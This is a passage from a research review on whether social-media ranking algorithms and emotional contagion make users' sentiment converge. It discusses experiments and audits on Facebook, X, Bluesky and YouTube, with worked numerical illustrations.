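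An effect that is tiny in standard deviations can still represent a fair amount of influence, because people differ greatly in how they write and the change to the feed was modest. A rough calculation converts the result to the scale of λ, the strength with which reading pulls people away from their own baseline in the worked illustration. If the feed withheld half of all positive posts on average, the share of remaining posts with positive words would fall from 46.8% to 30.5%, or by about a third. The average participant's share of positive words, a little over 5%, fell by 0.1 points, or about 2%. Participants' own tone therefore moved about a twentieth as far as the tone of their feeds. The same calculation for negative words gives about a tenth.

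A λ between 0.05 and 0.1 would lower within-group variance by 10 to 19% in the illustration, which is much less than the 36% at λ = 0.2 but not negligible. This range assumes that one week is enough for the full effect, and that people respond to ordinary differences between feeds as they did to the missing posts. The rainfall estimates of 1.75 and 1.29 are more than ten times as large. They also measure responses to the average tone of friends, because Coviello and colleagues' equation divides each friend's influence by the number of friends a user has. Both studies used Facebook posts from the same period, and Kramer worked on both. The smaller figures are easier to believe because they come from a randomized experiment.

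People who saw fewer positive posts also wrote 3.3% fewer words than their control group, and those who saw fewer negative posts wrote 0.3% fewer. A group's average tone could therefore change because some members write less, even if everyone's tone stays the same.

It is unclear whether the experiment changed anyone's mood. Kramer and colleagues concluded that friends' expressions "influence our own moods", and cited earlier research in which LIWC scores tracked self-reported well-being. However, the studies by Kross and colleagues found no such link on Facebook. A participant who saw fewer birthday greetings and holiday photographs may have written fewer cheerful posts because they seemed less appropriate that week. This would still count as contagion of expression, but it need not involve a change in feeling.

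#### The dispute over consent

Facebook did not ask the participants whether they wanted to take part. Kramer and colleagues argued that agreeing to the company's Data Use Policy, which everyone must do to open an account, amounted to informed consent. Two of the three researchers had worked at Cornell University, but its review board decided that the project fell outside its program for protecting research subjects because Facebook had conducted it for internal purposes.

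In July 2014, *PNAS*, the journal that had published the study, issued *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, a note by its editor-in-chief, Verma. American rules for research on people treat informed consent and the chance to opt out as best practice in most cases. Verma wrote that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow those rules, and that the editors had judged it appropriate to publish the paper. Verma nevertheless called it "a matter of concern" that the data collection might not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent and opting out. The note did not question the results.

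The later experiments described below asked volunteers to install a browser extension that altered their feeds. This solves the problem of consent but makes the samples smaller. A simple two-group experiment needs about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.02 standard deviations. The extension studies each had between 664 and 1,256 participants in total, so a non-significant result in one of them doesn't rule out an effect as small as the one in the Facebook experiment.

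### Hostile posts on X

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) asked people directly how they felt. Their 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, used X for ten days in the summer before the 2024 presidential election. For the first three days, X ranked their feeds as usual. For the next seven, a browser extension sent each feed to a server, where a large language model scored the political posts before participants saw them.

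The model checked posts for eight kinds of content, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. It counted a post as hostile if it contained at least four. Hostile posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw at the start. In one experiment, the extension moved these posts far down the feed, which cut participants' exposure by 91% relative to a control group. In a parallel experiment, it inserted hostile posts from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23%.

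Participants occasionally saw a short survey among the posts and used a slider to rate how angry, sad, excited or calm they felt, or how warmly they felt towards supporters of the other party. They also answered a longer survey the day after the study ended. Detailed figures come from the preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). The published abstract reports the same pattern and gives the change in warmth as more than 2 points in both directions.

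| Rating from 0 to 100 | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger, in the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, in the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |
| Warmth towards the other party, in the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Warmth towards the other party, afterwards | +2.1 | −2.5 |

Calm and excitement did not change. Anger and sadness did not change in the final survey, which Piccardi and colleagues take as a sign that the emotional effects were short-lived. But the final survey was less sensitive and could have missed a small change, because participants reported how often they had felt each emotion while reading social media in the past week, on only a five-point scale.

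The two experiments changed exposure by very different amounts, but anger changed by nearly the same amount in both, probably because of where the surveys appeared. In the experiment that moved hostile posts down the feed, the survey appeared where the first of a random selection of those posts would have been, so people in the control group answered just after reading a hostile post and people in the treatment group did not. In the experiment that added a hostile post, the survey appeared in the next available position. The 5-point changes in anger therefore mostly measure how people feel just after reading one hostile post, and are weak evidence of how a week of such posts affects a person's general mood.

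The change in warmth towards the other party lasted longer, at least until the day after. Piccardi and colleagues compare it to about three years of the rise in American affective polarization, though their figure leaves out warmth towards people's own side. An attitude towards a group may outlast brief irritation, but it is also less closely related to the tone of what people write. The experiment measured what participants reported feeling and how much they posted, replied and liked, but not how positively they wrote. The amount they posted, replied and liked did not change significantly.

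### Hiding toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, examined what people wrote. In the summer of 2022, they recruited 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, most of them through advertisements on Twitter. For two weeks, a browser extension only recorded what the users saw and did. For the next six weeks, it also hid toxic posts and comments from about half of them. It hid anything that, according to its software, at least three in ten people would call toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough that readers might leave the discussion.

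The intervention removed about 7% of the posts and comments on participants' screens and lowered the average toxicity of what they saw by 73%. The platforms' algorithms did not respond and kept offering the two groups equally toxic material. Relative to the control group, the toxicity of the posts and comments written by people who saw less toxicity fell after the change, by 30% of the average on Facebook and 25% on Twitter.

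That is a response of 0.34 to 0.41 relative to the change in what people saw, several times larger than in the Facebook experiment. The difference may be because this experiment lasted six weeks rather than one, or because rudeness spreads more easily than negative mood. But many toxic comments are replies to other toxic comments, so participants may simply have had fewer to reply to, without changing how they wrote in other conversations. Comparing only posts that start a new conversation would help to show whether their behavior changed more generally. Toxicity also differs from negative sentiment. A post about a bereavement is very negative but not toxic, while a rude joke may be both toxic and cheerful.

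Participants also used the platforms less, spending 9% less time on Facebook, for example, and more on other sites such as Reddit. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were more likely to open the comments. People may find such posts hard to ignore without enjoying them, which matters for ranking systems that learn from clicks and replies.

A second team, which included two of the same researchers, found that hiding toxic posts made people feel worse, the opposite of what we would expect if hostile posts make people angry. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks, with one wave of participants during the 2024 election campaign and another in the summer of 2025. They measured symptoms of anxiety and depression with two questionnaires that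 doctors use for screening.

Symptoms worsened by 0.15 standard deviations among people for whom the extension hid toxic posts. Scores on the anxiety questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 21, rose by 0.7 points, and the share of participants with at least moderate symptoms on either questionnaire grew by 12 percentage points. People are unlikely to have been reacting only to a disrupted feed, because symptoms did not change in an extra control group for whom the extension hid a similar share of posts at random. The treated group's symptoms were still elevated twelve weeks after the start.

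The researchers attribute the harm mainly to loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations. Even from an unpleasant argument, a reader can see that familiar people are around and care about the same things. Consistent with this, the harm was greater for participants whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary people they were close to, and close to zero for those who mostly used Reddit, where people gather around topics. Most of the hidden political posts with a recognizable affiliation came from the participant's own side. Filtering out hostile talk within a like-minded group may therefore remove company as well as anger.

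This is a single study, and its final sample contained 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled, though the researchers found no sign that dropping out depended on the treatment. The evidence on loneliness is more limited because the researchers added questions about it only after the first wave had finished its six-week survey. However, they registered the main outcome in advance, and the effect on it was similar in both waves.

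The two filtering studies make it harder to infer people's feelings from what they write. People who saw less toxicity wrote less toxically in the first study and felt worse in the second. The studies involved different people in different years, but if both results hold, a group's posts could become milder while its members become more anxious.

### Learning from likes and shares

So far the researchers have changed what people read. People also learn from how others respond to what they write. Suppose a user expects about 10 likes for any post, and an outraged one gets 30. In the simplest models of reinforcement learning, the user's expectation then moves part of the way towards the new result:

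new expectation = old expectation + α × (likes received − old expectation),

where α is the speed of learning. If α is 0.1, the user expects 12 likes for the next outraged post, and about 18 after five posts that each get 30. If calm posts still bring 10, outrage becomes more and more tempting, whatever the user's mood.

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) used software to identify moral outrage in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Users whose outraged tweets earned more likes and shares were more likely to express outrage later. The feedback may not have caused this, since a scandal gives people more to be outraged about and also makes readers more generous with likes. The researchers therefore ran two experiments, with 240 people in total, in which they controlled the feedback. Participants learned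 to express more outrage when it was rewarded.

Users also learned by watching, adjusting their outrage to what was normal among the people around them. In more ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was common, likes and shares had less effect on them. This learning of norms comes closer to a mechanism for convergence than anything in the exposure experiments. If everyone in a group picks up the same norm, members who start out calmer or angrier than the rest should move towards it, and groups with different norms should move apart.

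Rewards alone need not make a group's sentiment converge. If readers like one member's jokes and another's rants, the two members will learn to post differently. Brady and colleagues also did not measure whether members of a network came to differ less over time in how much outrage they expressed. Outrage is only one kind of negative expression, so a group could learn to express less anger and more sadness with no change in its sentiment scores.

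A more recent feed experiment suggests that people can misjudge a norm without changing their behavior. According to Northwestern University (2026), participants with an engagement-based feed came to see their network as more hostile towards the other party and underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. But their own posting, liking and sharing did not differ significantly from that of participants with other feeds. Behavior may change later than beliefs about norms, or people who think others tolerate rudeness may still dislike being rude.

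### Can short effects add up?

A reaction that fades within minutes could still matter if people have it many times a day for years. Whether it accumulates depends on how much of it is left when the next one comes. Suppose that each day's reading raises someone's anger by 5 points, and that a share φ of any rise carries over to the following day. With the same reading every day, the rise approaches

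5 / (1 − φ)

points. If nothing carries over, it stays at 5. Garcia and Rimé's φ of 0.57 for French tweets would give a ceiling of 11.6 points, though a φ that high is unlikely for one person's response to a feed. Even so, anger would reach 98% of its ceiling within a week, and would fade almost as fast once the feed went back to normal. Accumulation of this kind is limited, and an experiment of seven days would catch nearly all of it.

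Short-lived effects can produce lasting convergence only if people's baselines move. Suppose a person's usual tone moves each day by 1% of the remaining distance to the average tone of what they read, and this average stays fixed. It would cover 7% of the original distance in a week, 34% in six weeks and 97% in a year. A week-long experiment could easily miss the start of a change that would be nearly complete in a year. Habituation could have the opposite effect, if people who read hostile posts every day stop reacting to them.

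If the baseline moved, the effect would grow each week the altered feed continued, and much of it would remain after the old feed returned. Kramer and colleagues' experiment lasted a week, and their paper reports no later measurement. Piccardi and colleagues measured emotions again only one day after a week of treatment and found no significant difference. Stanford University (2025) says the team has released its tool's code, so other researchers could try the same reranking for much longer.

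The 2022 toxicity experiment is better suited to the question because it scored participants' own posts every day for eight weeks. However, the reductions of 25 and 30% are averages over the six weeks of hiding, so they do not show whether the effect was still growing at the end. The mental-health study has the longest follow-up of these experiments, and its effect persisted, but the effect ran opposite to emotional contagion and was measured with questionnaires instead of posts. A six-month trial of alternative rankings lasted even longer, but it changed the whole ranking, not just the emotional content.

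All of these experiments also changed the feeds of individuals rather than whole groups. A participant's friends mostly kept their usual feeds, so if the participant became a little calmer, the friends' unchanged posts would have tended to counteract the change. In a real group with a common feed, members would affect one another repeatedly, and the total effect could be larger than experiments on individuals can measure. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign whole communities to different feeds, follow a fixed cohort in each for months, and compare how much sentiment varied among members at the beginning and at the end.

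## Audits of what ranking algorithms show

A feed altered for an experiment may differ from what an ordinary ranking algorithm shows people. The algorithm might favour posts similar to the reader's own, posts with strong emotion, or both, and these would have different effects on a group.

Suppose three of the gardeners use chronological feeds in which 10%, 20% and 30% of posts, respectively, are angry. The table shows how different kinds of ranking might change their feeds.

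| Feed | Angry posts in each member's feed | Average | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | 10, 20, 30% | 20% | 20 points |
| More anger for everyone | 20, 30, 40% | 30% | 20 points |
| More of what each member already sees | 5, 20, 35% | 20% | 30 points |
| Both of these | 15, 30, 45% | 30% | 30 points |
| Half of every feed replaced with the same popular posts, 40% of them angry | 25, 30, 35% | 30% | 10 points |

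If people write a little more like what they read, only the shared popular posts would make these members more alike than a chronological feed would. Researchers mostly report averages, but three of the four rankings raise the average to the same 30%, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

### Two feeds for the same person

An audit compares the posts an algorithm picks for a user with the posts a chronological feed would have shown the same user at the same time. This controls for much of the effect of homophily. If an angry user follows angry people, both feeds will be angry, and only the difference between them reflects the algorithm. Studies that only count the likes and shares of angry posts can't separate the algorithm's effect from that of homophily.

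In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter this way for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). Their 806 American participants used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each participant's ranked timeline, using an overlay to hide them from the participant. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts the participant followed.

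Participants then read all the tweets in random order. For each one, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also judged which way it leaned, whether its author was hostile to the other side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about each side.

The table shows how far the algorithm's tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

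| Emotion | Expressed in the tweets | Felt by readers |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | +0.47 | +0.27 |
| Anger, political tweets only | +0.75 | +0.37 |
| Anxiety | +0.23 | +0.12 |
| Sadness | +0.22 | +0.09 |

Readers also felt happier after the algorithm's tweets, by 0.12 standard deviations, so ranking raised emotion in general and anger the most. Of the political tweets that the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological timeline, and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 38%.

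A reader who is already annoyed may see anger in a neutral tweet. To check for this, Milli and colleagues also had the language model GPT-4 label the tweets, and its labels gave the same overall pattern. A harder problem is that ranking also shapes the chronological timeline used as the baseline, because over the years people tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them. The ranked timeline also included tweets from strangers, so the comparison combines the effects of reordering tweets from familiar accounts and adding tweets from unfamiliar ones.

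### Own side or other side

Twitter's ranking algorithm showed people more tweets from political opponents, whereas an algorithm that mainly matched people with their own kind would have shown them fewer. Tweets from the other side made up 11% of political tweets in the chronological timeline and 16% in the ranked one. The share from the reader's own side barely changed, from 48% to 50%, while the share from neither side fell. Among tweets with a clear side, the share from the reader's own side fell from 81% to 76%.

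The algorithm showed participants more of their political opponents. After reading its political tweets, they felt worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own, by 0.08. These are reactions to single tweets, recorded moments after participants read them, and may not last.

Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but wanted its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed (by 0.18). Milli and colleagues then built a hypothetical feed from the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see. This feed had less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement-based one, and more happiness.

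The feed ranked by what people said they wanted was also more one-sided. Nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, mostly by removing opponents' tweets, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. On Twitter in 2023, ranking by what people reacted to therefore produced an angrier and slightly more mixed feed, whereas ranking by what they said they wanted would have made the feed calmer but more like an echo chamber.

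The second half of that comparison is less certain, because there were only about 20 tweets to choose from, half of which the algorithm had picked for engagement. Participants might have welcomed civil tweets from opponents if there had been more of them. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell much further and the timeline was no more one-sided than the existing ones. Politics may also be a special case. Milli and colleagues cite research on Facebook in which engagement-based ranking favoured people of the reader's own race or religion, and ranking by stated preference reduced that bias.

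The main results are averages across participants, so they provide little evidence about whether people on the same political side had more similar feeds under the algorithm. Because the data are public, another researcher could compare how much anger varies across those people's feeds in the two timelines. Ten tweets give only a rough measure of a person's feed, so the calculation would have to account for considerable noise.

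### Values and replies on X

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether ranking favours posts that match the reader's values. In September and October 2024, they asked 715 American users of X how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring. A language model trained on human ratings then scored each post for the values it expressed. Using only posts from accounts that each participant followed, the researchers estimated which values made a post more likely to reach the ranked feed.

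They compared each person's values with other lists using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the values in the same order and −1 if one list reverses the other.

| Compared with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values that the algorithm amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
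| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People followed accounts that shared their values, as homophily would predict. The correlation between users' own values and those in posts from accounts they followed averaged 0.302 and did not differ between Democrats and Republicans. From these posts, the algorithm tended to pick ones that fitted Democrats' values less well. In a replication, the correlation for the algorithm's selections was −0.199 for Democrats but 0.037 for Republicans, so only the result for Democrats looks secure.

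In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants re-ranked their feeds by values they had chosen, and the new order had no correlation with the engagement-based order. This suggests that engagement-based ranking is unrelated to users' values, whereas Epstein and colleagues' result suggests that it is opposed to them.

The algorithm amplified posts that expressed conformity, security and tradition, and demoted posts about caring, dependability and the protection of nature. Epstein and colleagues appear to have compared every participant with the same set of amplification estimates. If so, the negative correlation means that X favoured values that Democrats tend to rank low, which it could do without learning what any particular Democrat disliked. Favouring the same values for all users would make their feeds more alike, as the popular posts do in the gardeners'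 table. A post's values also don't determine its tone, since a post praising tradition may be cheerful or bitter.

#### The reply loop

In the familiar account of echo chambers, agreement breeds agreement. A user likes a post they agree with, the algorithm predicts more likes for similar posts, and the feed fills up with them. The positive correlations for likes and reposts fit this account. Epstein and colleagues propose that a second loop runs alongside it:

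1. A user sees a post that offends their values and writes an angry reply.
2. The system records the reply as engagement, whatever the user's reason for writing it.
3. The predicted chance that the user will reply to similar posts goes up.
4. Those posts rank higher, so the user sees more of them and has more chances to reply.

The second loop can be stronger than the first even if replies are rare, because X gave them so much weight. Under the 2023 weights of 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like, a congenial post with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.235. An offensive post with only a 1% chance of a like scores 0.14 if its chance of a reply is also 1%, but 0.41 once a few angry replies have raised that chance to 3%. With the lower reply weight that X published in August 2026, the congenial post and the offensive post with angry replies would score nearly the same.

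Such loops may level off, although Epstein and colleagues describe them as "runaway". If a user replies to 3% of offensive posts no matter how many appear, an accurate prediction of the reply rate stays at 3% and the ranking stops changing. It would keep shifting only if arguing made the user more likely to argue, or if the system raised its predicted chance of a reply just because the number of replies grew.

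The evidence that replies drive the mismatch is thin. Replies made up 6.8% of reactions, and the researchers had only 961 reactions with value labels, from 149 people, or about 65 replies from both parties together. The correlations also cover only what people replied to, so they don't show that X then gave them more of it. Epstein and colleagues also discuss another possibility, that the most popular posts across X happened to fit Republicans' values better. That could produce the gap between the parties even if Democrats wrote no angry replies. They say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

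Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* overstates its data when it reports that users engage more with content they disagree with. Likes and reposts were far more common than replies, and they mostly went to posts that matched users' values.

Some support for the reply loop comes from inside X. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest source of "ragebait", posts that provoke people into responding. According to Bier, X gave that predictor a 15-fold boost for friends' posts in July 2026, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Bier gave no data, but if he is right, audits from 2024 describe a stronger loop than X's users face now.

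The two loops could affect a group's sentiment differently. If agreement drives the ranking, members read one another's posts and may pick up one another's tone. If angry replies drive it, members read their opponents' posts and could all become similarly angrier without influencing each other. However, this second loop starts only for people who reply. Members who never argue would keep calmer feeds, and the difference between them and habitual arguers would grow.

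### Three feeds on Bluesky

Auditors of X can observe its algorithm but can't change it. Bluesky, a smaller platform with a similar design, lets anyone build a feed. A team led by the psychologist William Brady used this feature in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026). They recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans and randomly assigned each to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election.

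The engagement-based feed started with the posts with the most engagement across Bluesky in the past day and week, then selected those most similar to what the participant had engaged with before. The second feed was chronological. The third, which the team called "diversified extremity", promoted constructive political posts and demoted toxic ones. It also demoted political posts from people who had posted more than five times in 24 hours, roughly the most active 1% of users.

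The team collected about 20 million posts. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that the engagement-based feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more after it. These are relative increases, so if such content made up 10% of the chronological feed in both periods, it would have made up 13.7% of the engagement-based feed before the election and about 18% after it.

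Brady's team also compared the feeds with a sample of about six million posts from the whole platform. The chronological feed roughly matched the platform's overall mix of posts. The engagement-based feed substantially overrepresented emotional posts, moral posts and posts about social groups, and the diversified feed did so to a lesser degree. Participants with the diversified feed also enjoyed Bluesky more after the election than those with the engagement-based feed, which suggests that people don't need outrage to enjoy a feed.

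An election is a common shock, and here ranking magnified what people saw of it. Two groups could experience the same event but see very different amounts of anger about it. A researcher who finds that sentiment swung more in one group might attribute the difference to the members' politics when their feed is part of the cause.

The engagement-based feed drew on posts that were popular across the platform and matched them to each participant's history. The reported increases in outrage don't show whether this made participants' feeds more or less alike.

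### A false picture of the group's mood

People learn what is normal in a group largely from what they see its members do. Someone whose feed shows mainly the angriest tenth of a group's posts may conclude that the group is angry and start to write angrier posts too.

Suppose the five gardeners score 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, for an average of 5, but a ranking algorithm favours the gloomiest posts, so everyone believes the average is 3. If each member moves a fifth of the way towards 3, their scores become 2.2, 3.8, 4.6, 5.4 and 7. The variance falls from 4 to 2.56, so the members have converged, and the group's true average drops to 4.6. If they keep adjusting to the same false average, they will all approach 3, which was neither any member's starting score nor the group's true average.

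A feed that misrepresents a group's mood can make members' sentiment converge only if it gives them the same false impression. If it makes the group seem to share each member's existing mood, gloomy and cheerful members both have good reason to stay as they are.

Brady's team tested part of this chain by asking participants every week how each party felt about the other, how appropriate they found toxic political posts, and how appropriate they thought others on Bluesky found them. The answers showed that, as already mentioned, participants misjudged how hostile their networks were to the other party (particularly after the election) and how others felt about toxic posts.

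Two accounts disagree about how participants misjudged others' tolerance of toxic posts. Northwestern University quotes Brady as saying that participants underestimated how inappropriate others found the posts, which would mean they thought others more tolerant than they were. *Can we take the doom out of scrolling*, published by Kellogg Insight at the university's business school, reports the opposite, that participants underestimated how acceptable toxic language was. Both present the result as a surprise, but only the Kellogg version would have been surprising given Brady's earlier theory that charged posts make others seem more accepting of extreme views. The difference matters because people may write more abuse if they think their group tolerates it and hold back if they overestimate its disapproval.

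The choice of feed made no significant difference to participants' own posting, liking or sharing over the two months, so the experiment does not establish the last causal step, from what people see to what they do. Everyone had to engage at least three times a week, which may have evened out how much people did, though they could still choose their tone. Like the exposure experiments, this one changed the feeds of individuals, not of whole groups.

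*Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four preregistered studies, with 7,295 people, that used simulated feeds. Engagement-based ranking made moral and emotional political posts that favoured the participant's own side seem more normal than they were, and this misperception statistically accounted for stronger intentions to write such posts. The Bluesky experiment found no comparable change, perhaps because a real post has an audience that may object, while stating an intention in a study carries no such risk. The simulations also included a "bridging" algorithm, which reduced this content but led participants to underestimate how common some of it was.

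### Video platforms and automated accounts

The comparison with a chronological feed works less well on YouTube and TikTok, where recommended videos often come from channels the viewer doesn't follow. Researchers can instead have one automated account watch angry videos and another watch cheerful ones, for example, and record what the platform recommends to each. If the accounts are otherwise identical, the difference in their recommendations comes from their viewing history.

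This would directly test whether ranking matches people's tone, but the result depends heavily on how the researchers program the accounts. An account that watches every recommended video to the end will drift further than a person who skips most of them. An automated account also has no mood or habits, so researchers can use it to learn what a platform offers someone with a given history, but not whether a real viewer would start to write differently.

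Research on YouTube has mostly focused on extremism. As Milli and colleagues recount, studies found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which challenged an earlier, popular theory that recommendations led viewers down "rabbit holes" to them. Media Bias Detector's *Examining media coverage of misinformation* cites a study in which only 0.4% of recommendations led to videos from extremist channels. At that rate, someone who sees 50 recommendations a day would get one such video about every five days. But this average can hide large differences between viewers, and it does not measure the tone of the other 99.6%.

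According to a 2021 press report that Milli and colleagues cite, TikTok's algorithm predicted how long a user would watch a video as well as whether they would like it or comment. Watch time could therefore create a loop similar to the reply loop, in which a viewer who keeps watching upsetting videos is shown more of them without ever commenting. A study of posts and comments would miss this viewer.

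### What people choose to post

Audits treat the supply of posts as fixed and measure what an algorithm does with it. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking also changes the supply over time, because people learn which messages reach large audiences and post accordingly. The essay is a commentary on misinformation rather than a measurement, but its argument applies equally well to tone.

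A small ranking advantage could grow over time. In an invented example, 10% of a platform's posts are angry, ranking gives each angry post 20% more views than other posts get, and each month's mix of posts matches the previous month's mix of views. The angry share rises to 11.8% after one month and about 41% after ten. This could happen because people learn from likes and views to write angrily, or because calm people stop posting when nobody reads them. Tracking a fixed cohort would help distinguish the two explanations, since only learning changes how the remaining members write.

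If Clementson is right, the audits understate the effect of ranking. By 2023, Twitter's users had spent years posting for a ranked audience, and whatever they had learned from that shaped the posts in both of the timelines that Milli and colleagues compared. The difference between the timelines therefore leaves out that influence, as Milli and colleagues also note.

The lack of any change in posting on Bluesky is not strong evidence against the argument either. Brady's team changed what participants read, but the participants' own readers mostly kept their usual feeds. An angry post therefore brought much the same reward in all three conditions, so participants had no new incentive to learn from.

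Clementson uses the argument to reconcile two experiments on feeds. One, on Facebook and Instagram, found no measurable change in several political attitudes. The other, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), found that X's algorithm shifted some opinions. Ranking could transform the supply of posts in either case. This makes the argument harder to refute, because a null result in an experiment on individual users doesn't count against it.

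It is also unclear whether a change in what users post would make their posts more alike. If all users compete for the same large audience, they have reason to copy whatever style gets the most attention. But a ranking algorithm that is good at finding each writer's own readers would reward different styles in different members, as with the jokes and rants mentioned earlier.

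## Field experiments that switch or replace the algorithm

Audits measure what a ranking algorithm shows people. To find out whether the algorithm changes them, researchers have to give some users a different ranking and compare them with similar users who keep the usual one. Most of these experiments have measured political attitudes, so they are only indirect evidence about sentiment convergence. They are still the best evidence of how much a new ranking can change a person over weeks or months.

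### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The best-known experiments took place around the 2020 presidential election. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let academics design changes to the feeds of users who agreed to take part. According to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), Meta could reject a design only on legal, privacy or feasibility grounds, and the academic lead authors had the final say over the papers. The first four papers came out in July 2023, and three reported experiments.

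Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, and gave some of them a chronological feed for three months. On both platforms, these users spent much less time and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

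The chronological feed did not significantly change polarization over political issues, which the researchers had expected it to reduce, according to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*. It also did not significantly change affective polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

*Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) describes another experiment, in which some Facebook users saw no reshared posts for three months. They saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on fewer partisan stories. Their political attitudes did not change detectably, but they knew less about the news. Guess, who led both studies, told Princeton SPIA that more reshared content comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones.

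The most direct test of the echo chamber idea is an experiment reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023). The researchers first measured how much like-minded content people see. Facebook's software estimated each user's political leaning from 0 (left) to 1 (right), and the researchers counted a friend, page or group as liberal at 0.4 or below and conservative at 0.6 or above. The median American user got 50.4% of their content from like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources on the other side. About a fifth of users got more than three quarters from like-minded sources. Political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw.

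From 24 September to 23 December 2020, the researchers moved posts from like-minded sources down the feeds of about half of their 23,377 participants. They included posts that weren't about politics, because these can still signal political identity. They made the change as strong as they could without nearly emptying some people's feeds.

| Share of posts seen | Usual feed | Fewer like-minded posts |
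|---|---|---|
| From like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| From sources on neither side | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| From sources on the other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Uncivil posts, from any source | 3.15% | 2.81% |

Participants partly resisted the change. When they saw a like-minded post, they were more likely than people with the usual feed to react to it or comment on it.

None of the eight attitudes the researchers had chosen in advance changed measurably. These included affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and Nyhan and colleagues say they can confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of the eight. People who had joined Facebook recently responded no differently from long-time users.

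However, the experiment was a weak test of whether the tone of a feed affects the tone of users' own posts, because uncivil posts became only about 11% less common in the altered feeds. If participants' own incivility had responded as strongly as toxicity did in the 2022 experiment on hiding toxic posts, it would have fallen by about 4%. Based on the rates calculated from Facebook's emotional contagion experiment, it would have fallen by about 1% or less.

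It also tested only one part of the convergence question. In the worked illustration, the share of posts from a person's own group affects the gap between groups but not the spread within them. If real groups behave similarly, cutting like-minded posts tests whether echo chambers keep two political camps apart, but provides little evidence on whether people in the same camp become more alike.

### Disputes over the null results

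The researchers did not claim to know why attitudes had stayed the same. In UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023), Natalie Stroud and Joshua Tucker suggest that the algorithm changes may not have lasted long enough, that the platforms had already been around for many years, or that people have other sources of information. Neil Malhotra, another of the researchers, says in Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization* that people who find a feed less engaging may spend the time on cable television or other internet forums, where they can also see polarizing content. He adds that the results apply only to the algorithms as they were in the fall of 2020.

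Nyhan and colleagues also acknowledge that, for ethical reasons, they reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it. Increasing it might polarize people more than reducing it depolarizes them.

Iyer and Schroeder (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the First Studies*, object that surveys of stable attitudes rarely pick up the effects of short-term changes in a product. They cite a study in which a month away from Facebook changed what people reported experiencing but not their attitudes about others. They recommend that researchers also ask about specific experiences with content. Scoring the wording of users' own posts would probably be more sensitive too, since Kramer and colleagues detected changes in wording after a single week.

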